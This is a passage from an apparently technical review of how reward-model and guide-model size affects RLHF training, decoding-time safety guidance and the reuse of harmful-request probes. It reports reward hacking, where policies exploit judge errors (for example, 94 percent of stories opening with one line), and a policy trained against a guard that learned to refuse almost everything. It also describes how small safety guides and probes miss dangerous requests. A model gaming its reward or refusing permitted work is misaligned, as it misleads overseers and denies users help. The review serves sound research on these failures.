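This is the most direct evidence that the judge need not grow with the model it trains, but it covers only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that more sizes might reveal a trend. They also used a 6B model as their standard of quality, which could have missed errors that a 6B policy learned to exploit. They considered their policies too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

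A larger reward model also can't make up for a lack of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger ones didn't need substantially less data to pass this point, although Gao and colleagues note that some of OpenAI's other internal findings contradicted this.

### Smaller gains for larger policies

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, used much larger models. They trained a 9B policy with either a 9B or a 32B reward model and averaged the policy's scores on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The average was 50.7 before this training. When the policy wrote four answers per prompt during training, the average rose to 52.3 with the 9B reward model and 53.5 with the 32B one. With 16 answers per prompt, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6, so the larger reward model's advantage fell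 by half.

The policy did consistently better on reasoning with the 32B judge, but it did better with the 9B judge on AlignBench, which tests how well answers match people's preferences. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger judge had fitted noise in the preference data.

They then used the same 32B reward model to train policies of different sizes. The average gain on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4 percent for a 9B policy to 1.9 percent for a 200B one. This is weak evidence that the reward model was too small for the larger policy, because gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200B parameters, and better policies have less room to improve on any test.

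### Qwen3 judges from 0.6B to 14B

The most detailed recent test is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov varied the sizes of both judge and policy, using short stories as the task. They took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the standard of quality. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of 1,000 other pairs. They then used its verdicts on about 21,800 further pairs to train judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B.

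Each judge size came in two versions. An answer-only judge learned to output A or B directly. A reasoning judge wrote its reasoning first, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the 32B reference model's verdict. The judges then trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt. The judge compared them in both orders to reduce bias towards one position, and the online DPO algorithm made the preferred story more likely relative to the other.

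To track progress, the 32B model compared stories from different stages of training, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of R points means a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400))

so a model that is 100 points ahead should win 64 percent of comparisons. The table shows the average of each policy's five best ratings during training. The figure of 1,326 is calculated from the published difference between the two kinds of judge.

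| Judge size | Policy size | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 4B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Replacing the 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised a 4B policy's score by 163 points, enough to win about 72 percent of comparisons. Increasing the judge's size therefore kept helping well beyond the size of the policy.

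But doubling the policy's size to 8B while keeping the 4B judge added 178 points to the rating. This pairing was practically level with the large judge and small policy, since the 15-point gap between them corresponds to the leader winning 52 percent of comparisons. A 4B answer-only judge was still useful for a policy twice its size, but it is hard to tell how much of the rating came from training, because an 8B model probably writes better stories to begin with.

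With reasoning judges, by contrast, doubling the judge's size from a baseline of 4B for both models added 162 points, while doubling the policy's size added only about 76. But the 14B reasoning judge did slightly worse than the 8B one.

Larger policies peaked earlier in training, which is the best evidence for the argument that the judge must grow with the model it trains. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step training run, the 4B policy around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. The 4B policy's decline followed the usual pattern of overoptimization. In a separate set of ratings, its score under the 32B reference model fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its score under the judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

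Policy size alone can't explain the early peak, because the 8B policy trained with a 4B answer-only judge reached its highest rating at step 450. The reasoning judge also had 4B parameters and was also used to train an 8B policy. Unless the early decline was an accident of a single run, it must depend partly on how the reasoning judge worked or how it had been trained.

Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of size and judge type. In this formula, each doubling of the judge's size goes with 136 more points for answer-only judges and 116 more for reasoning judges. Each doubling of the policy's size goes with 176 and 119 more points, respectively. Because it has six coefficients fitted to only 16 results, the formula summarizes this experiment but is a weak basis for prediction. It also assumes that a larger judge helps small and large policies equally, which is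 the point in dispute.

All the models belonged to one family, all the main experiments concerned creative writing, and each combination had only one training run. No human rated the finished stories, which is a serious limitation because the reference model's ratings could be wrong. When the 4B policy with a 4B answer-only judge reached its highest rating, 94 percent of its stories opened with the same line. A human reader who saw several of them would probably have rated them lower than the reference model did.

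The comparison between answer-only and reasoning judges is also uncertain. The reference model was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have shared preferences with the answer-only judges. As a check, Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories. It preferred the story from answer-only training in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm an advantage.

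### Accuracy and teaching value

When Raychev and colleagues tested judges on human-written stories, reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. Yet policies trained with answer-only judges were rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. They also trained policies with successive versions of one 4B reasoning judge. The version saved after 250 steps was 79.2 percent accurate and produced a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, which was 82.3 percent accurate.

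One likely reason is that the accuracy test uses pairs of stories written by people, while during training the judge ranks two stories generated by the same policy. As the policy changes, its stories may become less like those in the test.

Errors also differ in how much damage they do. Each wrong verdict pushes the policy's weights in a direction that depends on the pair of stories. When errors are scattered, many of these pushes partly cancel, but when they all favour the same stock opening, the pushes add up, even at the same error rate. Raychev and colleagues show mathematically that equal accuracy can lead to different updates, but they didn't measure whether this caused the gap in their experiment.

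Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another property that accuracy leaves out. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a judge ranks answers, but a policy learns from the size of the differences between their scores. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across answers that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

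(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The same judge can therefore suit one policy and not another. In an invented example, a judge scores poor answers 0.10, decent ones 0.80 and excellent ones 0.82. A weak policy that writes poor and decent answers equally often has a reward variance of 0.1225. A strong policy that writes decent and excellent answers equally often has a variance of 0.0001. The judge ranks every pair correctly for both policies, but the minimum training time is about 11 times as long for the strong one, other things being equal.

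A policy could thus outgrow its reward model without exploiting any errors, because the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy now writes. Some algorithms, including those Hou and colleagues used, rescale the scores within each group of answers, which enlarges small differences but also any noise in them.

Experiments support the theory at small scale. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B policy, using an existing reward model as the standard of quality. They built a judge that ranked answers exactly as the standard did but kept the scores close together. It improved the policy more slowly than judges that ranked only about six in ten pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Accuracy still mattered, because it determined how much of the gain in a judge's score was a gain in quality by the standard. In a separate test of four public reward models, the best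 one for training depended on the policy. The policies had at most 3 billion parameters, so the results show that the match between judge and policy matters but don't isolate the effect of size.

Malik and colleagues found a related problem when they trained an 8B Tulu 3 policy with 17 different reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 could train about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring ones did much worse because they had started from a different model than the policy had. Even a reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tulu policy, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used to train the policy.

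Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of reusing the model itself. That amounts to retraining the component for each policy, which gives up most of the savings from reuse.

### Small judges that only select answers

A judge's accuracy predicts its usefulness much better when it only selects answers than when it trains the policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n selection, however close together its scores are.

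Some small judges are surprisingly accurate. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained a 400M model to pick the better of two responses in safety tests, which check whether a judge can tell when a refusal is appropriate. It was right 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.8 percent for a 70B reward model. The comparison may favour the small model, because it was given both responses together, while the benchmark normally has a model score each one separately. The small model was also trained only for safety, and a 400M model trained on safety, reasoning and chat together scored 79.2 percent on safety. Pan didn't use these models to train a policy or to select among many answers, so their accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee that they would work well for either use.

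A small judge tends to have more trouble as the number of answers grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge overrates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* with process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the result. These judges chose among solutions from a 7B policy, which answered 29.4 percent of the test problems correctly without a judge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after selection.

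| Solutions to choose from | 1B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| 8 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| 16 | 37.0 | 38.9 |
| 32 | 36.4 | 40.8 |
| 64 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe severe reward hacking by the 1B judge, meaning that wrong solutions with high scores misled it. The fall from 37.0 to 36.3 percent is too small to support this, because it is within the variation between repeated trials. In the table, however, the 1B judge stopped benefiting from extra solutions after 16, while the 3B judge kept improving. Even the 1B judge did much better than no judge.

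A larger judge, with 8B parameters, had a similar problem with a stronger policy, which solved 66.2 percent of the problems alone. Having the judge choose from 8 solutions raised this to 70.4 percent, and choosing from 64 raised it no further. The training labels may be partly responsible. To label a step, Zhang and colleagues had a weaker model try to finish the solution from there 16 times, and based the label on how often it succeeded. A judge trained this way is likely to give a low score to a step that only a stronger model could build on. In that case a developer would need new labels, and a larger judge might help little.

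Poor training can even make selection worse than chance. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models to distinguish the real continuation of a web page from other passages, then used two versions to choose among an 8B model's answers to school maths problems. One version did best with only a few answers to choose from. As the number grew, its results got worse and eventually fell below those of random choice. The other version differed only in having an added penalty for extreme scores during training, and its accuracy rose with the number of answers before levelling off.

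A small judge also saves the most compute when it is used for selection. In reinforcement learning, the judge runs only until training ends. In best-of-n, it has to score n answers every time a user sends a prompt, and guides that steer decoding also have to run for every prompt. Small judges are therefore most attractive in selection, where optimization exploits their errors the least.

### Getting more from a fixed judge

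A developer who wants to keep a small judge can limit how far training optimizes against it, most simply by stopping early. Gao and colleagues also tried the usual penalty on KL divergence. In their experiments it had much the same effect as stopping early, since at a given KL divergence real quality was no better with the penalty than without it. To know when to stop, a developer needs another measure of quality, because the judge's score keeps rising after real quality peaks.

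Developers can also retrain the judge on answers from the current policy. If they do this in k rounds that each cover an equal part of the distance d, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Four rounds would add about 1.39βd to real quality. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. If the estimate is roughly right, fresh data could partly substitute for a larger judge. But the judge's weights would change in each round, so the component would not be reused unchanged.

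Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, leave the judge as it is and give less weight to its most fragile verdicts. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. The advantage A of an answer is its score minus the group's average, and its sign determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the judge's last layer would have to change for the sign to flip:

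Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the judge's internal representation of the answer, and h̄ is the average for the group. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution. With ε = 0.1, an answer keeps 80 percent of its advantage if Δ = 0.5 and 20 percent if Δ = 0.125.

In tests on summarisation and instruction following, policies trained this way won more comparisons than those from competing methods in most settings. The method needs only one judge and no access to its training data, so it suits developers who reuse someone else's reward model. But it considers only changes to the judge's last layer. If a small judge has never learned to represent the difference between a safe answer and a subtly dangerous one, its score could be wrong yet stable under those changes, and the method would treat it as reliable.

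None of these measures helps if the reward leaves out something important. Qwen3-4B learned to refuse almost everything when its only reward came from Qwen's 4B guard, even though the two models were the same size. A larger guard with the same labels would not have rewarded helpful answers either.

### The experiment that would settle it

Raychev and colleagues varied the judge's size with a 4B policy and the policy's size with a 4B judge, but they didn't train an 8B policy with a judge larger than 4B. That combination is the crucial one. Let Q(P, J) be the best real quality that a policy of size P reaches with a judge of size J. The argument for a growing judge predicts that a larger judge helps a larger policy more:

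Q(8B, 14B) − Q(8B, 4B) > Q(4B, 14B) − Q(4B, 4B)

Each side compares two policies of the same size, so any advantage from being a larger model cancels out. For answer-only judges, the right-hand side is 163 points. To support the argument, an 8B policy with a 14B judge would have to score well above 1,808 (1,645 plus 163). A score near 1,808 would mean that larger judges help both policies about equally. A developer could then choose a judge size that fits the budget, without increasing it for every larger policy.

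A convincing experiment would test every combination of judge and policy size, with several training runs for each and the same labels for every judge. Training would continue past the peak to show whether larger policies reach it sooner, as they did with the reasoning judges. Recording the reward variance could also show whether a policy was exploiting the judge's errors or was no longer getting scores different enough to learn from.

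The grid should include wide ratios, such as a 0.6B judge with a 32B policy, because reusing the judge saves a developer the most there. To apply to safety components, the experiment would have to use safety tasks and count both harmful answers and needless refusals. People with relevant expertise would have to label at least a sample of the answers, because a reference model from the same family might make the same mistakes as the judges, and the experiment would then miss them.

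## When the larger model should overrule its small guide

A small guide can help a larger host on average and still give poor advice where the host needs help. A question that leaves a 70B model unsure may be just as hard for a 7B model. Developers could work around this if they had a measurable signal for when to ignore the guide. Several methods use the probabilities of the host, the guide or both to estimate this.

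### Asking the guide only when the host is unsure

Proxy-tuning shifts the host's logits at every token. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) instead uses a small tuned model, the guide, only when an untuned host is uncertain. The host generates text as usual while the probability of its most likely next token stays above a threshold, typically 0.3 or 0.4. When the probability falls below the threshold, the guide continues the text with up to 16 tokens. If this continuation reaches the end of the answer, the system keeps all of it and stops. Otherwise, the system keeps only the first word, and the host carries on from there.

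The guide supplies whole words because, when it supplied single tokens, Llama 2 hosts tended to extend its "Sure" to "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Passing words also lets the method combine models with different tokenizers, including models from different families.

The method assumes that an untuned host is uncertain at the positions where tuning would change its choice. Fei and colleagues checked this by comparing Llama-2-70B with its tuned version on maths problems. Where the untuned model's first choice had a probability below 0.1, the tuned model's first choice was different more than 90 percent of the time. The untuned model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions, but these included over 80 percent of the positions where it ranked the tuned model's choice below third.

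Nudging also assumes that a small tuned model would choose roughly the same words as a large one. At the positions where tuning mattered, the large tuned model's first choice was among the small one's top three in 65 to 83 percent of cases for Llama 2, depending on the task. For OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the range was only 38 to 47 percent. These figures overstate the agreement that matters for Nudging, which uses only the small model's first choice.

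The table shows average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Host and guide | Untuned host | Guide alone | Nudged host | Directly tuned host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B, 7B guide | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B, 2B guide | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B, 1B guide | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The nudged Gemma host closed 93 percent of the gap between its untuned and tuned versions. It closed 78 percent of the gap between the guide's own score and the tuned host's, which is still a good result for a guide about a fourteenth of the host's size. In most tests, the guide supplied only about 10 percent of the output, and much of that was formatting or phrases that introduce a step. On safety prompts, GPT-4o rated the nudged hosts about as safe as the directly tuned ones. In further Gemma-2 tests, a larger guide hardly improved the results, while a larger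 host improved them a lot.

The results were much worse with Llama 3. The nudged 70B host solved 68.5 percent of school maths problems, up from 39.7 percent untuned, but the 8B guide solved 73.3 percent alone. Fei and colleagues suggest that Meta's tuning had taught the 8B model real maths and programming skills, so the untuned host had little to add. Proxy-tuning had the same problem with CodeLlama. In such cases the guide should write more of the answer, but the host's uncertainty doesn't show this.

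A host can also be confidently wrong, which is a more serious problem for safety. In the earlier two-token example, both hosts strongly favoured the compliant token, so Nudging would not bring in the guide for either, whereas the logit offset made the first host likely to refuse. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their rule depends on a well-calibrated host, one whose probabilities match how often it is right.

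### Nine pairs with very different results

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested Nudging more widely, with nine models from three families on six benchmarks. They paired each of three guides (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with each of three untuned hosts (8 or 9 billion). The table shows the percentage of correct answers from one host, Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 questions per test.

| Guide | School maths (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
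|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 59 | 45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58 | 51 |

All three guides improved the maths results, though by very different amounts, and made the TruthfulQA results worse. On TruthfulQA, each combination scored within a point of its guide alone, so the larger host's advantage disappeared. The Qwen guide also made the Qwen3-8B host worse on all six benchmarks.

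Pairs tended to perform worse when the guide supplied a larger share of the tokens. Gan and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation on three of the six benchmarks (GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, a set of safety prompts) and put the danger level at roughly 20 percent of tokens. Two guides with the same host, Gemma-2-9B, can be compared on the full test sets.

| Test | Tokens from Qwen guide | Score with Qwen guide | Tokens from Llama guide | Score with Llama guide |
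|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.5% | 50 | 10.0% | 59 |
| TruthfulQA | 30.9% | 44 | 16.6% | 48 |
| XSTest | 35.4% | 47 | 22.9% | 90 |

The guide with the lower intervention rate did better on every test. But the Llama guide supplied 22.9 percent of the tokens on XSTest and still scored 90, so a rate above 20 percent is at most a warning sign.

Gan and colleagues suspect that a bad word from the guide leaves the host with odd text to continue, which lowers the host's confidence and triggers more guidance. The comparison above fits this explanation, because both guides were tested with the same host and questions. It also fits a simpler one, that Qwen's style is hard for the Gemma host to predict and its guidance is worse for unrelated reasons. Across different hosts, a weaker host could be less certain and less accurate with any guide. The correlation can't separate these causes, because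 nobody set the intervention rate independently of the models.

The researchers also looked for a simple way to predict which pairs would work. They measured how often the guide's word was among the host's 50 most probable tokens, but this did not correlate significantly with performance on any benchmark. With only nine pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the test rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one.

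A high intervention rate seems to be a symptom of a bad match between the guide and the larger model, rather than a problem in itself. Gan and colleagues tried rejecting all guidance once it exceeded 15 percent of tokens, and maths scores fell for all four pairs they tested. They fell from 27 to 25 and from 54 to 46 for two difficult pairs with the Qwen guide, and from 59 to 55 and from 67 to 58 for two better pairs. Each score is based on 100 questions, so the smaller drops could be chance, but there is no sign that the cap helped. The rate is still a useful warning of a bad match, because a developer can measure it on a small sample of prompts without labelling any answers.

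### Weighting advice by confidence

Gan and colleagues' remedy, BlendIn, keeps Nudging's trigger but mixes the two models' probabilities instead of always accepting the guide's word. The guide's weight is

α = p_guide / (p_host + p_guide) + 0.1 · P_host(t)

Here p_guide and p_host are the probabilities that each model gives to its own favourite token, t is the guide's favourite, and P_host(t) is the host's probability for that token. The system limits α to the range from 0 to 1, then picks the token with the highest value of

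α · P_guide + (1 − α) · P_host

Suppose the guide gives its top token a probability of 0.8, while the host gives its own top token 0.3 and the guide's top token 0.1. The guide's weight is 0.8/1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.74. Its token scores 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.62, and the system will choose it. If the guide's top probability were only 0.2, its weight would fall to 0.41 and its token would score 0.14. The host's top token would score 0.20 even if the guide gave it just 0.05, so the system would choose the host's token instead.

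The formula measures confidence, not correctness. A small guide that fails to detect a dangerous request phrased in technical language may assign a probability of 0.8 to the first word of a helpful answer. BlendIn would then give that mistake almost three quarters of the weight.

The reported gains are small. The headline 50 percent improvement was a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100, for one pair of models on XSTest. On the full test sets, that pair gained nothing, and BlendIn's largest gain over Nudging was two percentage points, within the margin of error. It is also unclear which settings work best. For Qwen guiding Llama on the full maths test, Gan and colleagues report a BlendIn score of 29 percent in the main comparison but 12 percent in a sensitivity test with the same default settings. In that sensitivity test, a fixed weight of 0.5 scored 28 percent.

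Some earlier rules handled confidence even less well. CoSec+, a method for making generated code more secure, accepts a token proposed by a small security expert if the host's probability for that token, divided by the expert's, exceeds 0.3. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoGATE* that this rule favours an unsure expert. If the host gives a token a probability of 0.1, the system rejects it when the expert gives it 0.8 (a ratio of 0.125) but accepts it when the expert gives it only 0.2 (a ratio of 0.5). The damage is greatest when both models are unsure, because the system then inserts a nearly random token.

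Hu, Luo and colleagues' method also requires the expert's top probability to exceed a threshold. They tested this with StarCoder-7B as the host, on tasks involving kinds of vulnerability that the expert had not seen in training. The requirement raised the share of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts was both working and secure from 32.8 to 35.2 percent. They also measured how much individual interventions helped, and found a range of thresholds in which the expert's confidence reliably predicted whether an intervention would help. This is more direct evidence than a correlation between whole model pairs, although it concerns code and a 7B host.

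A hard filter on the guide's tokens doesn't always help. Gan and colleagues tried accepting a token from Nudging's guide only if the guide was more confident than the host and the token was among the host's likely choices. This mostly did worse than plain Nudging. When Gemma guided Gemma, the maths score fell from 66 to 41. Without its guide, an untuned host lacks cues for how to structure an answer, so rejecting the guide's tokens can do more harm than accepting some bad ones.

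*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses the smallest model in the host's family as a safety expert and applies the expert's correction only when the two models' predictions keep diverging over several tokens. Sustained disagreement suggests that the choice matters, but it doesn't show which model is right.

### A guide that was unsure almost everywhere

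The smallest guide in this line of work is MARA, a network with about 4 million parameters that isn't itself a language model. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it reads the host's final-layer activations and accepts or rejects each proposed token. After a rejection, the system moves to the host's next most probable candidate. If the network rejects them all, the system uses the last one. Zhang and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with one model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm.

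MARA improved all seven hosts that Zhang and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. On three safety datasets, guided answers beat the unguided host's answers more often than they lost to them, by an average of 26 to 34 percentage points. The guide has about 1/2,000 as many parameters as an 8B host, but this ratio makes it look more independent than it is, because the host has already done most of the interpretation of the text. Like an activation probe, the guide depends on the host's width, so a developer can't attach the same one unchanged to a much larger model.

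In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain MARA's guide was about its decisions. They used entropy, which for a choice between two options is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), the value for a fair coin toss. MARA applied every decision the guide made, even though the guide's entropy was close to that maximum on most tokens, for both safety and ordinary prompts and throughout the answers.

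Their method, TUSA, gives the guide a confidence score of

C = ln 2 − H

where H is the entropy. A guide that is split 50 to 50 scores 0, one split 60 to 40 scores 0.02, and one split 90 to 10 scores 0.37. TUSA multiplies C by a measure of how rare the proposed token is in ordinary text, so that "the" counts for little and "trafficking" for a lot. The guide's decision applies only if the product reaches a threshold, which is a multiple of the average over the last ten tokens.

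With the best settings, the guide was active on 27 to 67 percent of tokens, depending on the host and test. The table compares TUSA with the original MARA. Each figure is TUSA's win rate minus its loss rate, averaged over five hosts. An answer wins overall only if it is both more helpful and less harmful. The averages for the first three tests are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall |
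|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF (safety) | +12.4 | +1.0 | +6.9 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | +14.1 | −5.9 | +4.2 |
| HarmfulQA (safety) | +8.4 | −1.3 | +3.4 |
| AlpacaEval (general) | +4.4 | +5.3 | +4.9 |
| JustEval (general) | +8.4 | +3.2 | +5.6 |

Skipping about half of the interventions improved the overall result on every test. Helpfulness and harmlessness both rose on the two general tests. On the three safety tests, however, most of the gain was in helpfulness, and average harmlessness fell on two. Harmlessness fell in eight of nine comparisons for the three Mistral hosts. Some of the interventions that TUSA skipped were evidently preventing harm, even though the guide was unsure about them. A developer who cares mainly about dangerous answers might reasonably prefer the original method.

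The choice of tokens mattered, as TUSA beat a version that skipped the same share of tokens at random by an average of 6 to 12 points on the safety tests. But the guide's confidence alone was a weak signal. Without the measure of rarity, the gain over MARA in one set of tests was 0 to 4.5 points, compared with 4.5 to 11 points for the full method. The moving threshold is another weakness. If the guide's confidence stays low for a long stretch, the threshold falls too, and a slight rise in confidence can then trigger an intervention.

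### How much guidance is best

Gan and colleagues found a correlation, but the amount of guidance in their data depended on how the two models interacted. Hu and colleagues deliberately varied the amount in their experiments on sparse junction steering, which gives better evidence about its effect. Their system consults the value model, which scores the host's most likely next tokens, only when the entropy of the host's prediction exceeds a threshold.

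Nearly all hosts paired with a value model of the same size did best when the value model steered between 20 and 80 percent of tokens. When a smaller value model guided a larger host, the best share was often lower. This fits the idea that a stronger host should overrule a weaker guide more often, though the size differences were modest.

These shares are consistent with the 20 percent warning level for Nudging, because choosing among the host's own likely tokens is milder than inserting the guide's word. A developer can't assume that a percentage that is safe for one method is safe for the other.

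An entropy threshold of about 1.0, the uncertainty of a choice among roughly 2.7 equally likely tokens, worked best across models and tasks. The hosts were less certain on harmful prompts, so the same threshold led to more steering there. Choosing which tokens to steer by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, by their position in the answer, or by the host's attention patterns. When the researchers steered every token, increasing the strength sometimes made answers much worse, but selective steering tolerated more strength.

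Hu and colleagues note that high entropy doesn't always mark an important decision and that a low-entropy token can have large consequences. Like Nudging, their gate can therefore miss a harmful continuation when the host is confident about it.

### Whether selective guidance rescues reuse

Supporters of reuse can reply that all these results are good news, because a simple rule for ignoring the small guide removes much of the harm without changing the guide's weights. Nudging offers the best support for this reply, since a 7B guide brought a 70B host up to the level of direct tuning while supplying few of the words. On this view, the early methods failed because they used a good enough guide too often.

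The reply is sound within limits, but it means developers have to fit the rule for when the guide intervenes as well as attach the guide. Zhu and colleagues chose TUSA's threshold multiplier separately for each host and test, using values from 0.38 to 1.5. An audit of the guide alone would reveal little about a system whose behaviour depends on when the guide is active. If larger hosts work best with fewer interventions, the guide may eventually contribute too little to justify running it, unless the few remaining interventions are the ones that prevent harm.

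Most hosts in the tests of selective guidance had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Nudging tested hosts with up to 70 billion, but its best results came from untuned hosts that needed help mainly with the form of an answer. These results provide little evidence about a capable host facing a request whose danger the guide can't recognise.

A decisive test would keep one guide of about 1B parameters and attach it to hosts of 8B, 32B and 70B from the same family. At randomly chosen positions, including some where the host is confident, the system would finish the answer several times from the guide's token and several times from the host's own. Graders with relevant expertise would then estimate the value of each intervention:

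u = P(good answer | guide's token) − P(good answer | host's token)

A good answer would have to avoid both harm and needless refusal. Because both branches start from the same text, u measures the effect of the guide's advice without the confounding in comparisons of whole model pairs. If u stayed positive at the guide's most confident positions as the host grew, selective reuse would work at scale. If u fell to zero or below even at those positions, the guide's confidence would no longer indicate when its advice helped, and no threshold on that confidence could fix this.

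## Whether shared training matters more than similar size

A shared model family doesn't guarantee that a component will work, since a Qwen guide made Qwen3-8B worse on all six benchmarks. When reuse fails, the cause could be a difference in size, in training history, or in both. Sorting the experiments by size and by training helps to separate these causes.

| | Similar size | Different size |
|---|---|---|
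| Related training | Probes for harmful requests kept their accuracy. Vectors for reasoning kept part of their benefit. A trait hidden in lists of numbers passed from one model to another. | The hidden trait did not pass on. Steering vectors kept most of their effect after mapping. |
| Unrelated training | The hidden trait did not pass on. Representations of genes kept their effect after mapping. | A small pair improved a larger host from another maker. Representations of genes kept their effect after mapping. |

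The top row of the table mixes two kinds of relationship. The related models of similar size share an ancestor, because a developer took one model's weights and trained them further. Related models of different sizes usually belong to one family and learn from similar data, but each starts from its own random weights. A failure in the top right cell could therefore come from the lack of a shared ancestor instead of the difference in size.

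### Probes on a model's successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after a developer replaces the model it was trained on. The study took probes trained on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied each one, unchanged, to two successors of the same size: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples.

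The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "kill" applied to a computer process and to a person. Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes' AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on their own base models, and it changed by −0.011 to +0.027 when they were moved to the successors. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053. New probes trained on the successors scored only 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused ones on XSTest, so a developer would lose little accuracy by keeping the old probe.

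The accuracy held even though the successors represented harm somewhat differently. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe can tolerate this because it measures activations along only one direction. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds, rotating the line between them by an angle θ leaves the probe with a share cos θ of the separation. AUC depends on the separation d, measured in units of the clouds' spread:

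AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 2, the AUC is 0.92, and a rotation of 30 degrees reduces d to 1.73 and the AUC only to 0.89. On the reasoning models, the reused probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than expected from the angle alone. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the training's effect was not specific to harm.

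AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, but an operator also has to choose a score above which the system blocks a prompt. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, even on the base models. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent, so the scores had shifted although the ranking had hardly changed. Thresholds also failed to carry over between benchmarks, as one that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A developer who reuses a probe therefore needs labelled prompts to choose a new threshold.

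The second benchmark also showed that the probes partly respond to alarming language. They beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench.

These results support the view that a common ancestor makes a probe reusable without changes. They don't show how a difference in size would affect reuse, because each successor was the same size as its base model. Tsatsos also cites an Anthropic study of models with hidden harmful behaviour. In that study, a direction for detecting the behaviour worked on other models with the same base but not on models with a different one.

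### Vectors swapped between variants of a model

A steering vector has to change what a model does, which is harder than ranking prompts. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train one vector for each layer of a model, without changing the model's weights. The vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six maths tests from 14.3 to 42.9 percent, close to the 43.8 percent reached by full fine-tuning.

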